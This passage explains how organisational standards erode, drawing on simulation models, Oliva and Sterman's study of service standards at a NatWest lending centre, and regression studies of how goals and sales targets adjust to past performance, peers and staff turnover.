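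Memory is the other difference between the two cases. A long memory protected the ward's standard but deepens erosion in the programme, and a small calculation shows both effects. Suppose people give no weight to an outside standard and allow fully for the drain. The ward then behaves like the earlier two-equation model without a drain and settles at

(T × M₀ + A × P₀) / (T + A)

where M₀ is the performance people remember at the start and P₀ is actual performance at that time. Say the ward now scores 80, and A is 6 months. The result depends on what came before.

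- If people remember a score of 100, the ward recovers to 96 when T is 24 months, but only to 90 when T is 6.
- If people remember a score of 60, and temporary staff have just raised it to 80, the ward slips back to 64 when T is 24 and to 70 when T is 6.

Slow memory therefore protects a standard only when past performance was better than present performance. When past performance was worse, slow memory pulls an improvement back toward the old level. A manager who inherits a poor service needs the improvement to last until it becomes normal, which takes longer when memories are long.

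### When the weight itself falls

In the model where half the weight goes to the target, every organisation reaches its target eventually. But real programmes have deadlines, and people may stop believing in a target they expect to miss. Barlas and Yasarcan therefore let w depend on progress.

Participants compare the days of full effort they still need with the days they have left. Full effort can raise performance by up to 15 points a day, while decay takes away as much as 10, so participants count on a net gain of 5:

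ratio = [(target − perceived performance) / 5] / days left

If the ratio is 0.7 or less, participants are fully motivated. As the ratio rises above 0.7, their motivation falls, reaching zero at about 2. Motivation sets both w and the share of their full capacity that participants can use. When decay is at its maximum, performance starts to fall once motivation drops below two-thirds, because the most participants can then do is less than 10 points a day.

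A target of 750 requires 130 of the 200 available days at full effort, a ratio of 0.65. A target of 1,000 requires 180 days, a ratio of 0.9. In both simulations, the participants' own goal falls at first and then recovers. When the target is 750, performance reaches it and stays there. When the target is 1,000, performance improves considerably, but then participants see that they will miss the deadline, and everything declines until the end.

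Barlas and Yasarcan say this collapse happens because 1,000 can't be reached in time. By their own figures, though, 180 days of full effort would have been enough when the programme began, with only 20 days to spare. Participants who start with doubts don't make a full effort, so the target seems to become impossible partly because they doubt it.

In a second version, participants also judge themselves over a shorter period. They estimate how much of the remaining distance they could cover in the next 12 days, and this estimate also affects w. Much lower targets fail in this version than in the first.

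| How participants judge progress | Target | Result after a 200-day programme |
|---|---|---|
| Against the deadline | 1,000 | Improvement, then collapse |
| Against the deadline | 750 | Performance holds at 750 |
| Against the deadline and the next 12 days | 600 | Stagnation, then participants give up |
| Against the deadline and the next 12 days | 450 | Some recovery, then participants give up |
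| Against the deadline and the next 12 days | 400 | Performance reaches 400 and holds |

Twelve days of full effort are worth 60 points. If short-term motivation declines along the same curve as long-term motivation, participants give the target no weight until performance comes within about 120 points of it. They would have to reach 480 before giving any weight to a target of 600, or 280 for a target of 400. Performance rises in the early weeks because everyone accepts the target at first and takes some time to abandon it, but this initial effort raises performance by only a limited amount.

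The difference between 400 and 450 is small on a scale that runs to 1,000, but the outcomes are very different. In the ward with a constant w, a slightly higher outside standard always meant slightly higher performance. Here it can mean much lower performance, because it can lead people to give the standard less weight.

Speed can also affect the final level when w depends on progress. If participants took longer to abandon the announced target, performance would have more time to get close enough for them to believe in it. Barlas and Yasarcan report no runs that vary the speed in this version, so the size of this effect is unknown. The formula without T holds only if the outside standard keeps its weight while people are falling short of it. It might lose weight during a long shortfall, because people may decide that the standard is unrealistic.

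### A target that management keeps adjusting

A manager can't know in advance that a target of 400 will work and 450 will not. A target of 400 may also be far below what participants could achieve with more time. Barlas and Yasarcan's solution is for management to revise the target continually, using only what it can observe, which in their model is performance and its history. Management does not know the participants' private goal, motivation or capacity.

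The rule works in three steps:

1. Management measures the recent rate of improvement and extends it over the next 90 days, or over the time left if that is shorter. The result is the provisional target.
2. If the provisional target is too modest, management raises it to a minimum, which is current performance plus half a point for each day of the same period.
3. The target may never exceed 1,000, the best performance the organisation could hope for.

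With 90 days ahead, the minimum is 45 points above current performance. Closing that gap takes nine days of full effort, which is within the 12 days over which participants judge themselves. This probably explains much of the rule's success, because people who would dismiss a target of 600 can see that a target 45 points away is within reach.

In the simulations, management starts with a target of 900, which is far too high. It soon lowers the target, with some oscillation, until performance begins to respond. It then raises the target as performance improves, and the participants' own goal follows. When the programme lasts 200 days, performance reaches about 500, compared with 400 under the best fixed target in the same version, and nobody gives up at the end. Performance reaches 750 with 350 days and the full 1,000 with 500 days.

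Progress is slow in all three runs, averaging about 2 points a day, which is less than half of what participants could manage at full effort. Under the rule, slower progress is the tradeoff for a target that people continue to believe in.

The minimum target is also a floating goal. It depends on current performance and its trend, so it falls when performance falls. Unlike traditional performance, it always stays some way above the current level, much like the goal Meadows recommends, which follows the best past results. But it has no fixed level, so if performance fell from 700 to 300 in the middle of a long programme, the minimum target would fall from 745 to 345. Barlas and Yasarcan test the rule only on programmes that begin with poor performance, where there is no earlier standard to lose. A ward that used to score 100 would also need a fixed lower limit.

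Barlas and Yasarcan chose values they considered reasonable for the constants behind these results, such as the 90 days and the half point a day. They say that anyone applying the model would have to estimate the constants from data and interviews. The same is true of w and T in the ward. Only measurement can show whether a real organisation gives its official targets half the weight, a tenth or none.

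## What happened when an eroding standard was measured in a bank?

Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, used records from a lending centre of the British bank NatWest to estimate how fast a standard erodes. The standard was the time that staff thought they should spend on each customer's order. It fell during the 50 weeks of data, and Oliva and Sterman found no sign that it rose again in quiet weeks.

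### The lending centre

In 1990 the bank began moving back-office work from its branches to central offices in cheaper locations. The centre in the study served 20 branches in London's West End (Oliva, 2001, *Tradeoffs in Responses to Work Pressure in the Service Industry*, a companion article for managers). Its staff handled personal loans, credit cards and small business accounts. Orders came in as phone calls, letters and daily computer lists of problem accounts, such as those with missed payments. Staff completed most orders by writing to or calling the customer.

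In Oliva and Sterman's model of the centre, 78 people handle about 2,070 orders a week and spend a little over an hour on each. Management wanted every order processed within 24 hours and checked tasks against standard processing times, but it had no measure of customer satisfaction it trusted. In *Developing a Theory of Service Quality/Service Capacity Interaction*, Senge and Oliva (1993) had already argued that service businesses tend to have this problem. Because quality is hard to measure, they control what they can measure, mostly expenses and the flow of work, and invest too little in quality and capacity.

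The model's central quantity is work pressure, the shortage of staff time as a share of the time needed. Suppose this week's orders would take 2,200 hours at the usual standard and the staff can work only 2,090. The shortage is 110 hours, so work pressure is 5%.

### How busy weeks lower the standard

Staff can respond to pressure immediately by taking shorter breaks and then working overtime, or by cutting corners and spending less time on each order. Both responses are balancing loops because they clear the backlog. At a work pressure of 5%, staff at the centre worked 1.8% more and cut the time per order by 3.2%. Together these changes were enough to keep up with the orders, but cutting corners contributed more than the extra work. Of the 15 loan officers Oliva interviewed, 14 admitted that in very busy periods they put less effort into documenting transactions and selling additional products.

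Managers can also hire, but this takes much longer. Those at the centre analysed the weekly figures only at the end of each month, and took about four months on average to change their estimate of how many staff they needed. Once they had authorised a post, filling it took about seven months. In the model, a newcomer is 35% as productive as an experienced colleague and needs about 12 weeks to catch up.

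Meanwhile, staff begin to treat the shorter time per order as normal. This is the goal erosion loop. In the next busy week, they start from that lower standard and cut corners further.

Managers make the problem worse by misreading the figures. When orders take less time and nobody measures quality, managers conclude that staff have become more productive and lower their estimate of how many they need. With 2,070 orders a week at just under 1.08 hours each, the centre needs about 2,230 hours of work. If the standard falls by 4%, it needs roughly 90 hours less, equivalent to two and a half full-time posts. The shortage then looks smaller, and managers have less reason to hire. Oliva calls this "false learning". If the number of staff then falls too, pressure returns and staff cut the time per order again, which he calls the "death spiral".

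Overtime can also backfire, because tired people get less done. In the model, though, productivity falls only if people work more than about 14% above normal for several weeks. Staff at this centre worked far less overtime than that, and avoided burnout by giving customers less time.

### Inferring a standard that nobody recorded

Anyone with the centre's records can calculate the actual time per order. The time that staff considered right is in no record, so Oliva and Sterman had to infer it. They assumed that staff start from the standard and shorten it under pressure:

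time per order = standard × e^(−0.64 × work pressure)

When there are staff to spare, work pressure is negative and orders take longer than the standard.

If work pressure is the same in a week in March and a week in September, staff should spend the same time per order in both unless the standard has moved. If they spend 64 minutes in March and 62 in September, the formula implies that the standard has fallen by about 3%.

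Oliva and Sterman applied this reasoning to all 50 weeks at once. They let the standard follow the actual time per order by exponential smoothing, with one adjustment time when it fell (Td) and another when it rose (Tu). A computer then searched for the values that brought the calculated times closest to the recorded ones.

The best estimate of Td was 18.8 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.3 to 29.0 weeks. If staff kept working at a steady level below the standard, the standard would fall halfway to that level in about 13 weeks. The estimate of Tu was so long that the standard would effectively never rise. The published version of the model uses 813,564 weeks, or more than 15,000 years. That version also gives management's quality goal no weight in what staff regard as acceptable, so this standard depended entirely on past practice.

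The method treats any slow fall in the time per order that work pressure can't explain as erosion of the standard. But the data could look much the same if staff were getting quicker with practice or the orders were gradually getting simpler.

Oliva estimates that the standard fell 4% over the period. It fell only slightly, despite an adjustment time of about four months, because staff usually went only a few per cent below it, and only when they were busy.

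### A lasting rise in orders

Oliva tested the model with a single, permanent 10% increase in orders. The simulated centre begins in balance, with no overtime and no cut corners. Because every order still has to go out within 24 hours, the centre must immediately process 10% more.

| Response to 10% more orders | After 5 weeks | In the end |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work by existing staff | 3% | None |
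| Time per order below the current standard | 5% | None |
| Fall in the standard itself | 2% | 5.4% |
| Extra staff capacity | None | 4.1% |

By the end, capacity had risen 4.1% and time per order had fallen 5.4%. Output is capacity divided by time per order, so these changes account for the whole 10% increase (1.041 / 0.946 = 1.10). If the standard had held, the centre would have needed 10% more capacity. It added less than half of that because, by the time managers had hired and trained people, the lower standard had removed the need for the rest.

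Work pressure returns to zero about 38 weeks after the rise in orders. By the new standard, nobody is working overtime or cutting corners, and the centre clears its orders within a day. The centre has coped with the extra demand on every measure that management watched. If orders later returned to their old level, staff would have time to spare, but with these estimates the standard would stay at its new level.

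### Why ordinary variation is enough

The standard eroded even without a permanent jump in demand. When Oliva and Sterman ran 500 simulations in which demand varied from week to week but had no trend, the standard eroded by 3.1% a year.

The asymmetry between Td and Tu explains this only in combination with something else. Suppose first that the goal has no influence on performance. Performance spends half its time at a distance a above a fixed average and half at the same distance below it, switching quickly compared with Td and Tu. Let x be the goal's distance from the average, negative when the goal is below it.

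When performance is high, it is a − x above the goal, so the goal rises at (a − x) / Tu. When performance is low, it is a + x below the goal, so the goal falls at (a + x) / Td. The goal settles where the two rates are equal:

(a − x) / Tu = (a + x) / Td

which gives

x = a × (Td − Tu) / (Td + Tu)

If the two times are equal, x is zero and the goal settles at the average. If Tu is longer, the goal settles below the average, by at most a. Even a goal that never rises stops falling when it reaches the level of the bad weeks. Asymmetry alone therefore makes a goal too low but doesn't make it fall forever.

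At the lending centre, however, staff start from the standard when they decide how long to spend on an order. The good and bad weeks are variations around the goal itself, so when the goal falls they fall with it. If a is now the size of the swing as a share of the goal, the goal rises at a / Tu half the time and falls at a / Td the other half. On average it changes at a rate of

(a / 2) × (1 / Tu − 1 / Td)

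as a share of its current level. Unless Tu and Td are equal, this is never zero, so there is no level at which the goal settles. In the model, only a technical minimum of six minutes per order would eventually stop the fall.

With Td at 18.8 weeks and no upward revision, swings of 2.24% are enough to cause a loss of 3.1% a year. The table uses swings of this size throughout and lists the results alongside those of the simulations.

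| Upward adjustment time | Goal when performance varies around a fixed 100 | Yearly fall when performance follows the goal | Yearly fall in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as downward | 100.0 | 0 | 0.3%, not significant |
| 10% longer | 99.9 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Twice as long | 99.3 | 1.6% | Not reported |
| No upward revision | 97.8 | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The swing was chosen to make the last row match, so the 10% row is a better test, and the formula is not far off there. Oliva and Sterman found slight erosion with equal speeds, but it was too small to distinguish from zero.

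The weekly variation in the model is easily large enough to produce the simulated loss. In the published version, orders and the number of staff who turn up each vary with a standard deviation of about 4%. Together they give the time per order a standard deviation of about 3.4%. If the variation follows a bell curve and good weeks count as zero, the average shortfall is about 0.4 standard deviations. The yearly loss would then be 0.4 × 3.4% × 52 / 18.8, or about 3.8%. The simulated loss is probably smaller because the number of staff lags behind the falling standard, which leaves the centre with slightly more people than it needs.

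The argument holds even if the standard can rise slowly, and 50 weeks of data are limited evidence that it can't rise at all. If Tu were two years, the same formula would still give a loss of about 2.5% a year.

A standard may fall more easily than it rises because managers who have counted a shorter time as a productivity gain will see a return to the old time as a loss. Staff may also regard a longer conversation in a quiet week as a luxury, and a short one in a busy week as proof that the job can be done in less time. The estimate can't distinguish between these explanations.

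Growth can erode a standard even without asymmetry. When Oliva and Sterman made the two speeds equal but let demand grow by 3% a year, the standard fell by 1.7% a year. Hiring lags behind growing demand, so the centre is nearly always a little short of staff and has more busy weeks than quiet ones. At the estimated speed, a lasting shortage of about 1% of capacity is enough to cause that fall. This shortage acts like the steady drain in the hospital ward. A lower standard also makes the growth easier to handle. If each order takes 1.7% less time every year, a centre with 3% more orders needs only about 1.3% more capacity.

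### Was the fall an efficiency gain?

A 4% fall in the time per order saves about two and a half minutes on an order of just over an hour. A bank might well welcome that, and if staff have simply learned to do the same work faster, the lower standard is progress. The centre's managers saw the fall that way.

The main evidence against this is lost business. Staff were meant to sell loans and other products while serving customers, and Oliva reports regressions in which the fall in the standard over the period corresponded to a 50% reduction in expected sales. A cut of two and a half minutes could plausibly cause so large a loss if staff saved the time mainly by skipping the sales conversation, which fits what they said in interviews. Oliva adds that the sales figure understates the cost, because rushed staff also make more mistakes in documents and redo more work.

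The sales estimate is much less certain than the arithmetic of the loops, because it comes from one centre over a short period and sales could have fallen for other reasons. Lending officers complained that centralisation had made selling difficult because customers felt they had become a number. If that feeling spread during the year, some of its effect could appear in a regression as an effect of the shorter time per order. Some of the bank's gains were also real, since its lending centres had made the loan book less risky by applying the same criteria to everyone.

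*When Does the Devil Make Work?*, a study of a restaurant chain, found that servers put more effort into selling as their workload rose, and less only above a threshold that the chain had not reached. The bank's staff sold less under pressure, apparently because the bank was past that point or because they had less reason to sell.

Still, the sales figures and the interviews both suggest that staff were leaving out part of the job. A pure efficiency gain would not explain why 14 out of 15 people admitted it.

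### What could have stopped it

Oliva and Sterman used the model to test policies. The base case in these tests loses 1.28% a year, less than the 3.1% in the runs with steady demand, so it makes more sense to compare the policies with one another than with the earlier figures.

| Policy | Change in the service standard per year |
|---|---|
| Base case | −1.28% |
| Outside goal with half the weight | −0.77% |
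| Goal set above full customer satisfaction | +0.86% |
| Combined policy | +1.39% |

Giving an outside goal half the weight removed only 40% of the erosion, whereas in the ward model any constant weight on an outside standard eventually stopped the decline. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an average yearly change cannot show whether the standard would level off later. The outside goal also has little effect at first. In the published model, customers tolerate small lapses, so quality drops by only 5% if an order gets 10% less time than they expect. Staff who take half their idea of good quality from management and half from what they already deliver would feel a shortfall of about 2.5%, which gives them little reason to slow down when orders are piling up.

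A goal above full satisfaction works better because staff still fall short of it when no customer is complaining, so they feel pressure to spend more time on each order before quality visibly declines. Meadows's advice to base standards on the best past results relies on the same effect, though here management has to choose the level and keep insisting on it.

Oliva describes three ways to protect the standard, and recommended using them together:

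- The bank could add staff sooner. Authorising and filling a post took 11 months in all, and Oliva thought the bank could realistically halve that. Faster training would have helped little, because only about 6% of staff were new at any one time.
- It could make staff less willing to cut corners, for example by paying more for overtime, standardising more of the work, or making them aware of what poor service costs.
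- It could state a clear standard of quality and monitor performance against it.

Oliva writes that no single policy was enough to stop the erosion. In the tests above, a goal beyond full satisfaction reversed it without the other measures, but Oliva is right that the policies help in different ways. Faster hiring prevents further losses, but the centre can recover what it has already lost only if somebody pushes staff above their current standard.

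The reinforcing loops can also help the bank once they are reversed. *Death Spirals and Virtuous Cycles* (Oliva and Sterman, 2010) presents a later, more general model of services, in which better quality can bring in resources that pay for further improvement. Oliva and Sterman still find that asymmetries and nonlinearities bias such organisations toward erosion, so this kind of improvement requires the right mix of policies. These results, like those for the bank, come from simulations.

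### How much can one bank show?

The study was partly protected against finding only what its designers expected. *Empirical Validation of a Dynamic Hypothesis* (Oliva, 1996) reports that the theory came from an earlier project with Hanover Insurance, an American company, so Oliva was testing an existing idea on new data. He estimated each decision rule separately from data on that decision, then ran the whole model with only weekly demand and absence as inputs. On average, the model's results were within 2% of the recorded values for each of six series, including hours worked, orders processed and time per order.

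A close fit over one year supports the equations but doesn't rule out other explanations, especially at a centre that was still settling in. When the simulation begins, 14 of the 78 staff are newcomers, about three times the usual share. New staff become faster as they learn, and Oliva acknowledges that the build-up confounded some of his tests. To address this, he restarted the model from a balanced state. The standard still eroded, which shows that the loops can produce erosion without a start-up period. But because the model's parameters come from the centre's actual records, the test can't show how much of the fall in those records came from the loops and how much from people learning their jobs.

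Other services may respond to pressure differently. Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018), in *Load Effect on Service Times*, reviewed research on how workload affects the time a service takes and found that service times can rise, fall or change direction more than once as workload increases. On toll roads in New York, for example, drivers paid more quickly in heavy traffic, partly because those who had queued were more likely to have their change ready, and no one had lowered a standard. Delasay and colleagues name Oliva and Sterman among those who proposed a general model of services based on only one or two such mechanisms, and argue that no single response predominates.

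Oliva expected the response to depend on the work. In a fast-food restaurant, where the process is standardised and training is short, he expected staff to work harder and managers then to hire, with few corners cut. He expected health workers to work extra hours first, because of their professional standards and sympathy for patients, and to spend less time with each patient only if the strain continued. Processing insurance claims is more like the lending centre's work, because each case is different, hours are limited and new staff need long training.

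*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* also claims that whole industries often get locked into eroding standards, but it has less evidence for this than for its result about the bank. Oliva and Sterman cite an American index of customer satisfaction with services, which had dropped by five percentage points since 1994. Like the shortfall felt at the help desk, satisfaction depends partly on expectations, so the index could also have dropped because customers expected more. Their model of the bank avoids this problem by holding customers' expectations fixed, but nobody can do that for the customers of an entire economy.

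## How quickly do people and organisations revise their standards?

The bank's adjustment time of 18.8 weeks comes from one office over one year. Other researchers have studied how goals respond to performance in business games, in a financial services firm and in the bonus plans of large companies. They mostly report regression coefficients for periods ranging from one round of a game to a full year, so the coefficients must be converted before the speeds can be compared.

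### From a coefficient to an adjustment time

Suppose a regression finds that a goal closes a share b of its distance from performance in each period. Under exponential smoothing, the share of the distance that remains after a period of length h is e^(−h/T). The two descriptions match when 1 − b = e^(−h/T), which gives

T = −h / ln(1 − b)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a goal closes half the gap each quarter, T is 1 / 0.69 = 1.44 quarters, or a little over four months. This is almost exactly the speed at the bank. If it closes half the gap each year, T is 1.44 years, so a coefficient means little without the length of the period.

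| Share of the gap closed per period (b) | Adjustment time, in periods |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.5 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | 1.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 |

When b is small, T is approximately h / b. The help desk manager who closed one-twelfth of the gap each month therefore had a T of about 12 months (11.5 by the exact conversion).

Studies of organisations usually start from an equation that Cyert and March published in 1963:

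new goal = a₁ × old goal + a₂ × own past performance + a₃ × peers' past performance

Because the three weights add up to 1, this is the floating goal with an outside standard, in different notation. In each period the goal moves a fraction b = a₂ + a₃ of the way towards a mixture of own and peer performance, in which peers have a weight of w = a₃ / (a₂ + a₃). If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the period is a quarter, T is 1.44 quarters and w is 0.4.

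According to *Sticky Aspirations* (Greve, 2002), goals adjust quickly when managers focus on current performance and slowly when they focus on the past.

### Sales targets at 388 companies

Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, studied sales targets that companies had put in writing. American public companies report how they calculate bonuses for top executives, and many of these reports include a sales target for the year. For example, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, could earn his full cash bonus for 2016 if the company reached $215.6 billion in net sales and $60.0 billion in operating income. Luo and Shinkle collected sales targets set by 388 companies between 2006 and 2016 and estimated how each target depended on the previous year's target, the previous year's sales and the median sales of companies in the same industry.

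Last year's sales had a weight of 0.844 and last year's target only 0.051. The weight on peers was 0.008, too small to distinguish from zero. A company that aims for $10 billion and sells $8 billion would start the next year with a target of roughly $8 billion.

The weight on the old target is the share of the old distance that remains after a year, so T is −12 / ln(0.051), or 4.0 months. If b is the weight on past sales, T is 6.5 months. The two estimates differ because the regression does not force the weights to add up to 1, and they add up to about 0.9.

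Neither figure is precise, because last year's target and last year's sales are so closely correlated (0.981) that the regression can separate their effects only through the amounts by which companies missed or beat their targets. Each company also contributes only about five years of data on average. Luo and Shinkle's method compares each company with its own average, which in such short series tends to understate the weight of the previous value, so real targets may change somewhat more slowly than the estimate suggests.

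The conversion also leaves out a delay. A company sets its target once a year, based on the year before, so if sales collapse in January, the target doesn't respond until the following January. With a continuous adjustment time of four months, the target would start to move as soon as sales fell. The average age of the performance behind an annual target is h / b, or about 12.6 months here, compared with T under continuous smoothing.

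### Is a sales target a standard or a forecast?

In a business game, researchers can ask managers for their targets. Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, studied groups that represented the top management teams of simulated companies. They played Markstrat, a marketing game, and stated sales targets for two brands in questionnaires. Lant compared three explanations of the targets:

- **Attainment discrepancy.** The team starts from its old target and adjusts it for the amount by which sales beat or missed it.
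- **Rational expectations.** The target is the best forecast that the available information allows.
- **Adaptive expectations.** The target is a forecast, which the team corrects by part of its last error.

The attainment discrepancy model gave the most robust description of the targets. In its usual form it is

new target = c + β₁ × old target + β₂ × (sales − old target)

Both β₁ and β₂ were positive, so teams raised their targets after beating them and lowered them after falling short. If c is 0 and β₁ is 1, the equation becomes exponential smoothing, with β₂ as the share of the gap closed. *Rationalizing Organizational Change* (Sakhartov and Folta, 2013) reports that Lant also tested this simpler rule, and that the fuller equation predicted targets better. This is partly because the fuller equation includes the simpler rule as a special case, so it can always fit the same data at least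 as well. But Lant also found that, unlike in simple smoothing, targets tended to be optimistic and did not always move in small steps.

Optimism raises the level at which a goal settles. If a team closes a share b of the gap between goal and performance at every revision and also adds a constant c, the goal settles c / b above steady performance. A team that closes half the gap and adds 2 points ends up with a goal 4 points above its performance. In the hospital ward with a steady drain, that much optimism would have removed two-thirds of the decline.

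This optimism may not carry over to real companies. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* (Mezias, Chen and Murphy, 2002) used field data from a single firm and again found positive effects of the previous goal and of the attainment discrepancy, but the constant in its regression was slightly negative and not significant. *Setting the Bar* (Keum and Eggers, 2018) reviews this study and one other that observed goals directly, and concludes that both offer little support for a general tendency to aim above or below what past results and peers suggest. Games and companies may differ because people in a game lose little by missing a target.

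Sakhartov and Folta raise the more basic problem that a sales target may not be a standard at all. They simulated agents who had no goals. In each of 30 periods, an agent used past incomes to choose whichever of five strategies had the highest expected utility. Sakhartov and Folta then ran the earlier studies' regressions on these agents, with expected income in place of sales targets. The effects of the previous value, the discrepancy and the comparison with peers all had the same signs as in the earlier studies.

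We therefore can't tell from the signs whether managers were stating what they would accept or what they expected to sell. Lant's comparison with rational expectations doesn't settle the matter either. Sakhartov and Folta object that the rational model in that test did not allow people to learn from their forecasting errors, which sensible forecasters would do. They say that their simulation does not invalidate the earlier research, and they don't conclude that real managers have no goals.

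The difference between a forecast and a standard matters for eroding goals. Customers might learn within a week to expect the help desk to answer only 70% of calls in time, and still be angry about it years later. If researchers surveyed what service customers expected, they would find a very short adjustment time. To learn how long the pressure to improve lasts, they would have to survey what service customers would accept, and they would find a long adjustment time.

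Some researchers infer goals from behaviour instead of using stated targets. They calculate a goal from past performance at several possible adjustment speeds, then keep the speed that best predicts when organisations change course. When Sakhartov and Folta applied this method to their agents without goals, it still produced a best value of 0.5 for b, which corresponds to an adjustment time of 1.44 periods.

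Sakhartov and Folta also simulated agents who did have goals. The regressions detected the influence of the agents' own past performance at all 14 values of b they tried, including 0.05 and 0.65, which correspond to adjustment times of about 19 periods and 1 period. Researchers can therefore be right that a goal exists but badly wrong about how fast it adjusts. The estimate of 18.8 weeks for the bank also came from behaviour, but the loan officers' own accounts of cutting corners gave a separate reason to believe that standards had slipped.

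Stated targets have another weakness, because managers choose them with an audience in mind. Keum and Eggers studied the annual earnings forecasts that managers publish. Companies with high debt, which were under more pressure to attract resources, set more aggressive targets. Managers set more cautious targets when missing them would hurt more, for example when many shareholders were small, short-term institutional investors. Luo and Shinkle prefer bonus targets because these are meant to motivate managers rather than impress investors. But executives whose pay depends on a target have a reason to want a low one, and they can use a bad year to argue for one, so some of the rapid adjustment in bonus targets could come from bargaining.

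### How much do peers count?

Mezias, Chen and Murphy found that social comparison moved a unit's goal toward the level of its peers. They measured the comparison as the unit's own performance minus that of similar units, and found that it had a negative effect on goals. The comparison therefore lowers the goal of a unit that is ahead of its peers and raises the goal of one that is behind.

Suppose the coefficient on the attainment discrepancy is 0.5, the coefficient on social comparison is −0.2 and β₁ is 1. The new goal then puts a weight of 0.5 on the old goal, 0.3 on own performance and 0.2 on peers, so w is 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4, as in the earlier example. If a branch performs at 70 while its peers perform at 90, its goal settles at 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78.

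Comparison with peers keeps a standard from falling only while the peers' own performance stays high. If the same staff shortage reduces every branch's performance to 70, the goal settles at 70, just as it would without peers. A shared decline is therefore much more dangerous than a local one, even if people constantly compare themselves with others.

An organisation's standards can erode further when it judges itself against others. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes goals that specify a level of performance from goals based on the average or on rank. A company that aims to be among the top three of ten can meet its goal every year while all ten get worse.

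In Luo and Shinkle's data, w is only about 0.01, which seems to contradict the field study. Their measure of peers may explain much of the difference. They used the industry's median sales in dollars, and a company 20 times the size of the median firm has no reason to aim for that figure. The units of one financial firm, as in the field study, are easier to compare. Luo and Shinkle themselves connect the weak result to uncertainty about which companies count as peers.

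### Setting and measurement

The best evidence that the setting affects how quickly people and organisations revise their standards comes from comparisons that use the same measure throughout, such as Luo and Shinkle's comparison of industries.

- In industries with strong recent growth in sales and profits, companies gave more weight to their old targets and less to last year's sales.
- In unstable industries, they gave less weight to old targets and more to last year's sales and to peers.
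- In industries with many competitors, they gave more weight to last year's sales and less to both old targets and peers.

The effect of industry growth is large compared with the average weight on the old target, which is 0.051. In an industry with growth one standard deviation above average, a company would give its old target a weight of about 0.17, and its adjustment time would be roughly 7 months instead of 4. At one standard deviation below average, the estimated weight is zero or slightly negative, so the old target would have no influence after a year. Targets therefore follow performance most closely in weak industries, where performance is more likely to be falling.

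*Aspiration formation and attention rules* (Berchicci and Tarakci, 2022), a study of American manufacturers, also links these weights to volatility. The manufacturers' goals concerned toxic chemical waste, so the idea is not confined to financial targets.

Comparisons between studies are much harder to interpret. The table puts the bank and the sales targets on one scale.

| Standard | Share of the gap closed | Adjustment time | Average age of the performance behind it |
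|---|---|---|---|
| Time per order at the bank, when falling | 50% a quarter | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| Sales targets, from the weight on the old target | 95% a year | 4.0 months | 12.6 months |
| Sales targets, from the weight on past sales | 84% a year | 6.5 months | 14.2 months |

The adjustment times describe different things, although they look similar. At the bank, researchers inferred an unwritten standard from weekly work, and it moved only downward. The companies' figure is for a written target, which can move either way on a schedule that depends on the financial year. That annual cycle accounts for most of the difference in the last column, so the difference is weak evidence about whether executives change their minds more slowly than loan officers.

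There is too little evidence to treat four months as a general constant. Luo and Shinkle counted only eight published studies that measured organisations' goals directly, and most studies in their review covered a single firm or industry. The standards measured are also ones people use constantly at work. A standard that people rarely think about, or regard as a matter of principle, could change at a very different speed.

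### When the people change

Staff turnover can also lower a group's standard, because newcomers take what they find as normal. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists judged losses against the fish stocks at the start of its own career, and so overlooked earlier losses.

Both processes can be combined in one adjustment time. Let G be the average standard in the group. Individuals revise their standards with an adjustment time T, which moves the average at a rate of (P − G) / T. People stay D years on average, so a share 1/D of the group is replaced each year. If each newcomer adopts current performance, P, in place of a leaver's standard, which is G on average, replacement moves the average at (P − G) / D. Adding the two rates gives

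1 / T_group = 1 / T + 1 / D

If individuals take 10 years to adjust and stay for 5, the group's adjustment time is 1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 3.3 years.

| Individual adjustment time | Average stay | Group adjustment time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 years | 3.75 months |
| 1 year | 5 years | 10 months |
| 10 years | 20 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| Never adjusts | 5 years | 5 years |

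Turnover matters most for standards that people hold firmly, and makes little difference when individuals adjust within months, as the bank's staff apparently did. If performance falls by one point a year, people who take 10 years to adjust and never leave will eventually feel a shortfall of 10 points. If they stay for 5 years on average, the average shortfall is only 3.3 points, although no individual has become more willing to accept poor performance.

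The formula assumes that people leave at random, however long they have been there. If everyone stayed exactly five years and never changed their mind, the average standard would fall in a straight line and reach the new level when the last person who remembered the old one left. With random departures and the same average stay, 37% of the original group would still be there after five years.

Newcomers may also learn their standards from colleagues. If a newcomer's first standard is halfway between current performance and the group's average, turnover has half the effect, and the adjustment time in the example rises from 3.3 to 5 years. If newcomers fully adopt the group's standard, turnover has no effect and the adjustment time is the full 10 years.

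Researchers can tell which process is at work by surveying staff and recording their length of service, but not from the average standard alone. Suppose the help desk has an individual adjustment time of 10 years and an average stay of 5 years, and performance drops from 90% to 70%. Five years later, staff who were there before the drop would have a standard of about 82%, newcomers would have a standard of 70%, and the average would be 74.5%. If people had instead adjusted within months, old and new staff would have about the same standard.

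Newcomers can also bring a standard with them from professional training or a previous employer. In that case, turnover pulls the group toward an outside standard, E, with a weight of

w = T / (T + D)

With T at 10 years and D at 5, the weight is two-thirds. If performance stays at 70% and new staff arrive expecting 90%, the group's standard settles at about 83%. If new staff instead learn what is normal on the job, it settles at 70%. Faster turnover therefore protects the standard when newcomers arrive with a higher one, provided the places that train them don't lower theirs.

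## When is lowering a goal the better choice?

A standard can be too high from the start, or become too high when circumstances change, even though the hospital ward and the bank both lost something when their standards fell. According to The Systems Thinker's article on drifting goals, lowering a goal is sometimes wise, and the hard part is telling a legitimate adjustment from erosion.

### What past results can teach

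People may stop trying to reach an impossible goal, as participants did in Barlas and Yasarcan's simulations. Past performance also helps show what is possible, and people who ignore it can choose badly. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved this in *Case-Based Optimization* (1996) for people who face the same choice repeatedly.

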